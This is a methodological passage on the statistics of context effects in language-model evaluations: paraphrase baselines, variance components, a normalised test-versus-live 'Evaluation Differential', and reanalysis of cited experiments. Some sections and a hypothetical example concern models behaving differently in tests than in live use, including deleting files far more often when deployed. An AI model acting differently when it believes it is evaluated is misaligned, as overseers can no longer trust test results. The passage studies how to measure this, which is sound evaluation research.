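A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is zero. The ratio therefore compares the context effect with the noise in 20 samples. If wording truly had no effect, taking 2,000 samples per wording would shrink the baseline to about 0.012 and raise the ratio to about 18 without changing the context effect. Removing the sampling noise from the baseline would leave zero here, so the ratio would be undefined.

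With only four wordings per context, the data are compatible with a standard deviation between wordings of up to about 13 percentage points (an approximate one-sided 95% limit), so an estimate of zero doesn't show that wording has no effect.

The ratio can also mislead because $D$ compares averages over four wordings, while each paraphrase gap compares two single wordings. Averaging over four wordings halves the noise, so if the context had no effect, the ratio would be about 0.5 instead of 1. A fairer ratio replaces $D$ with the mean absolute size of the 16 gaps between one wording from A and one from B. That mean is also 0.225 in this example, because A has the higher rate in every pair, but it would be larger than $D$ if B had the higher rate in some pairs.

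The ratio also depends on the measure. If we square the gaps before averaging, the mean is 0.0625 between contexts and 0.0158 within them, a ratio of 3.9 instead of 2.1. JSD and KL behave like squared gaps when differences are small, so they tend to give larger ratios than TV or flip rates.

The excess keeps the original units and stays finite when the baseline is close to zero. But 0.225 is a signed gap, and noise doesn't inflate signed gaps on average. Subtracting 0.108 therefore cuts it almost in half for no good reason.

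Subtraction is more appropriate for unsigned distances, but it works properly only if they are squared first. In the earlier example with independent shifts in log-odds, the standard deviation was 0.4 from wording, 0.3 from context, and 0.5 in total. Subtracting 0.4 from 0.5 gives 0.1, a third of the context's contribution, while subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives the correct 0.3. Here the same procedure gives $\sqrt{0.0625 - 0.0158} \approx 0.216$, which is much closer to the raw gap than the simple excess of 0.117.

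### Standardised differences and ranks

The *standardised difference* in the table divides the context gap by the standard deviation between wordings (0.089). It has the same problem as the ratio, because with 20 samples per wording, most or all of that standard deviation may be sampling noise.

The term "standardised effect" is also ambiguous. Many analysts instead divide by the standard deviation of individual responses, which is much larger because each response is either a refusal or not, and get 0.46. Both figures are legitimate, but readers cannot tell whether a standardised effect is large unless the study names the standard deviation it used.

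Ranking the context gap among the paraphrase gaps avoids division. The context gap of 0.225 is larger than eleven of the twelve paraphrase gaps, and the exception is the 0.25 between A's second and fourth wordings. A rank works for any measure and isn't sensitive to a single extreme paraphrase. But it stops growing once the context gap is the largest, so gaps of 0.26 and 0.90 would have the same rank.

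Turning the rank into a p-value is also risky. Ranking the context gap among all 13 gaps gives $2/13 \approx 0.15$, compared with 0.029 from relabelling the wordings. The ranking treats the other twelve gaps as separate observations, though they come from only eight rates, and it again compares an average over several wordings with gaps between single wordings. Relabelling the wordings and recomputing the same gap each time avoids both problems.

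### Shares of variance

With several items, wordings and samples, the analyst can estimate how much each contributes to the variation in responses. The usual framework is *generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing. As *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, it replaces a single error term with separate *variance components* for sources such as raters, test items and occasions. For a context comparison in which every item uses the same context lines, a suitable model is

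$$y = \mu + \alpha_i + \gamma_c + (\alpha\gamma)_{ic} + \omega_{w(c)} + (\alpha\omega)_{iw(c)} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score of one response, such as 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The item shifts the score by $\alpha_i$, the context by $\gamma_c$ and the wording by $\omega_{w(c)}$. The two bracketed terms let context and wording affect some items more than others, and $\varepsilon$ is the random draw. Opposite changes on different items cancel in the context term but appear in the item-by-context term.

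When every combination has the same number of responses, the averages at each level are enough to calculate the variance components. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) does this to separate differences between texts from differences between the language models that score them, and reports each component as a share of the total variance.

The eight-wording example has only one item, so the item terms drop out. The estimated variances are 0.022 for context, 0 for wording and 0.239 for sampling, which puts the context's share at 9%. This share depends heavily on how many responses the analyst averages before computing it:

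| What varies | Share due to context |
|---|---|
| Single responses | 9% |
| Averages of 20 responses to one wording | 65% |
| Averages over four such wordings | 88% |

All three shares come from the same variance estimates. Averaging reduces the noise but not the context effect. Similarly, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* finds that noise between repeated runs accounts for much of the variance for individual items on a safety benchmark, but less than 0.5% of the variance of the benchmark's mean.

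The share also depends on whether the two contexts are treated as a random sample of possible contexts or as the only two of interest (fixed). The 9% is for a random sample. Treating the contexts as fixed would roughly halve the share, and seems more natural for test and live use because the experimenter chose those two contexts deliberately.

A single bad paraphrase can greatly change the shares of variance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* attributes 2.7% of the variance of the mean to four prompt wordings, whose accuracies ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%. The paper excludes that wording because it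 changed the answer format. In a context study, a similar mistake could make a real context effect look negligible.

The average effect of wording can also hide effects that depend on another factor, such as the judge. On the safety benchmark, wording alone accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) similarly tests whether its results depend on the choice of prompt by using the whole variance decomposition, including interactions between prompts and models, instead of the average effect of each prompt. It also calculates intervals for its reliability coefficients that reflect the uncertainty in the variance components.

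Estimating these interactions requires repeated responses. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs per combination because, with only one, the highest-order interaction can't be separated from random noise. A context study with one response to each wording of each item has the same problem, because a difference between two responses to an item could come from the wording or from random variation between draws.

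Variance components are probably more useful for planning and for error bars than as percentages. For one item with $m$ wordings per context and $K$ responses per wording, the standard error of the context gap is

$$\mathrm{SE}(D) = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_W^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{mK}\right)}$$

In the example, the standard error is 0.077 if wording has no effect, so the context gap is 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the standard deviation between wordings is 13 points, the standard error is 0.120 and the gap is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. Collecting more responses per wording would shrink only the second term.

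Ignoring the first term can cause serious errors in large studies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports a simulation with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model responses. With 2,000 comparisons per sample, 95% intervals computed from one judge and one prompt wording contained the average over all the judges and wordings only 78% of the time. Adding data narrowed the interval around the result for that one combination.

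### The normalised Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a standardised version of the Evaluation Differential (test minus live use) for comparisons between different behaviours and models:

$$\mathrm{nED} = \frac{\mathrm{ED}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{pool}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \sigma_{\mathrm{pool}} = \sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_D^2)}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the score over all test-like contexts and all responses to them, and $\sigma_D^2$ is the corresponding variance for live use. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and its recommended value is between 0.001 and 0.01. The result can be read like Cohen's $d$, a common effect size that expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

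For the first wordings in the example, the refusal rates are 0.60 and 0.35, so the variances are $0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$ and $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.2275$. The pooled standard deviation is 0.483, and the normalised differential is $0.25/0.483 \approx 0.52$. With all four wordings, the normalised differential is 0.46. Unlike the ratio to the paraphrase baseline, it doesn't systematically grow with the number of responses.

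However, the denominator combines the variance from wording with the variance from sampling. For a yes-or-no behaviour with average rate $P$ and rates $p_w$ for the individual wordings,

$$P(1-P) = \text{average of } p_w(1-p_w) + \text{variance of } p_w$$

For yes-or-no behaviours, the normalised differential depends only on the two average rates (and $\epsilon$), so it can't show whether a context effect is larger than the effect of rewording. For example, suppose one model refuses half the time under every wording, while another always refuses under half the wordings and never under the rest. Both have a variance of 0.25, although wording has no effect on the first model and completely determines whether the second refuses.

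The normalised differential is also unstable when responses hardly vary. If a model always refuses in tests and never in live use, both variances are zero and the differential is $1/\epsilon$, which is between 100 and 1,000 in the recommended range. This can easily happen for a single task at temperature 0. The choice of $\epsilon$ can also change how we interpret small effects. If a judge's average score is 0.900 in tests and 0.895 in live use, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each, the differential is 2.5 with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 0.45 with $\epsilon = 0.01$.

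For rare behaviours, the scale can make a serious difference look small. In the earlier example, the model deletes files in 0.01% of test runs and 2% of live uses, so deletions are 200 times as common in live use. Yet the normalised differential is about −0.20, which is a small effect by the usual convention for Cohen's $d$.

The formula's variances are for a single task, so an analyst with many tasks has to decide whether to include differences between tasks in the denominator. Suppose the refusal rate falls from 0.95 in tests to 0.85 in live use on half the tasks, and from 0.15 to 0.05 on the other half. The raw differential is 0.10 on every task. The normalised differential is 0.34 if the analyst computes it for each task and averages the results, but 0.20 if they pool all the responses first.

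Vishwarupe and colleagues treat the raw differential as the main figure for policy and recommend reporting both.

### An experiment with five writing contexts

Trhlik and colleagues compared context effects with a paraphrase baseline in their study of models choosing between countries. Each prompt began with a line that set the context, such as "You are writing a reddit post", and a line after the options told the model to complete the writing task and choose. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing. The study used five models and the five contexts described earlier. Each model compared all 105 pairs of 15 countries on six traits in every context, 20 times in each order, for a total of 126,000 prompts per model.

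For each model, trait and pair of contexts, the researchers used a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines evidence from all 105 country pairs. They kept only choices that stayed the same when the order of the two countries was reversed. Of the 300 combinations, 37% showed a significant difference between contexts. The share for Llama-3.3-70B alone was also 37%, compared with the 10% reported above for paraphrases.

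The test adds up signed differences over the country pairs, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel. The sign of each difference also depends on which country the analyst lists first. A separate test on the countries' ranks avoids this problem and gives similar results, with 35.6% of cells significant across contexts and 8.9% across wordings.

The control used only one alternative wording per context, on one model. The rewordings mostly replaced single verbs, such as "writing" with "composing", so the 10% may not hold for other rewordings. When the researchers repeated the context comparison with the alternative wording, the number of significant cells rose from 22 to 31 out of 60. As they point out, the context effect persists under the new wording, but the increase also suggests that the count is quite sensitive to wording or chance.

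The size of the context effect relative to the effect of paraphrasing depends on which contexts are included. One of the study's measures is the North–South gap, which is how much better countries in the Global North rank on average than those in the Global South. On subjective traits, this gap ranged from 0.67 rank positions for the video script to 2.68 with no writing task. The average difference between two contexts was 0.88 positions, about six times the average change of 0.15 from paraphrasing. Without the video script, the averages were 0.30 for contexts and 0.10 for paraphrases, so the context effect was only about three times as large. The researchers describe the paraphrase effect as an order of magnitude smaller than the context effect, but they compare the average paraphrase effect with the range of 2.0 positions between the two most extreme of the five contexts.

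In another experiment, models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money or preventing a death. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure has no baseline because the paraphrase control covered only the country experiment. Sampling noise would push the ratio above 1 even if the contexts made no difference.

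The paper also reports shares of variance from an exploratory experiment on emotion and personality in free text. Nine models each wrote five texts on each of 100 topics in all five contexts. Classifiers scored every text on 11 traits, such as joy and openness. For each trait, the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of model and context, then divided the variance of those averages into three parts. On average, about 40% came from differences between models, 40% from differences between contexts and 19.8% from the interaction, which measures how much the effect of context differs between models.

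The 19.8% applies to averages of 500 texts, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual texts. The decomposition has no separate term for noise, so any remaining noise counts mainly as interaction. Each context had only one wording, so we can't tell the effect of wording from the effect of context.

The underlying differences were also very small. For conscientiousness, the interaction accounted for 19% of the variance, but the average scores for all models and contexts fell within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Trhlik and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that model rankings on these traits are noisy, not that the models behave very differently across contexts.

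### Comparing models of different consistency

Normalising can reverse a ranking of models by how sensitive they are to context. A model whose responses are more consistent has a smaller baseline, so its normalised effect can be larger even if the context changes its behaviour less. The table shows three invented models with sampling noise already removed:

| Model | Context gap (points) | Mean paraphrase gap (points) | Ratio |
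|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
| Y | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Z | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

Model Z has the smallest context gap but the highest ratio. The raw gap is useful for predicting how many more requests a model will refuse in live use, while the ratio is more useful for judging whether the context matters more than an ordinary rewording. A study should report the raw effect and the baseline for each model, because readers can't recover either from the ratio alone.

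The same pattern appears in Yang and colleagues' MedQA experiment. After a gender swap, the 70B model changed about half as many answers as the 8B model, but the ratio of those changes to its paraphrase baseline was higher (1.23 compared with 1.06). Burnat and Davidson's pilot can't be used to check whether its two Llama models follow this pattern, because it has no paraphrase baseline.

Counting significant results has a similar problem, since less noise makes an effect of the same size easier to detect. When Trhlik and colleagues repeated the country experiment on Llama-3.3-70B at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8, between 25 and 31 of the 60 cells differed significantly between contexts, compared with 22 at temperature 1. The range of the North–South gap hardly changed. It was 1.74 to 2.08 positions at the lower temperatures and 2.04 at temperature 1.

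The contrast was stronger when the model answered without reasoning. The number of significant cells rose from 22 to 41, but the difference in the North–South gap between the video script and no writing task fell from 2.0 positions to 0.97. The model also made the same choice in both orders more often, 87.7% of the time instead of 81.6%. The researchers suggest that reasoning adds more noise than context effect. The version without reasoning also used the same final instruction in every context, and this smaller difference between contexts may explain part of the smaller effect.

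Consistency may also have influenced the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the most significant cells, 33 of 60, and Llama-3.1-8B had the fewest, 15. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context increases with capability. But Claude also made the same choice in both orders about 86% of the time, compared with 76% for the Llama model, which left more usable data and probably less noise. Consistency doesn't fully explain the differences, since Qwen was the least consistent of the five models but had more significant cells than two of the others. To test whether more capable models are more sensitive to context, the researchers would need to compare the sizes of the shifts directly, with a paraphrase baseline for every model.
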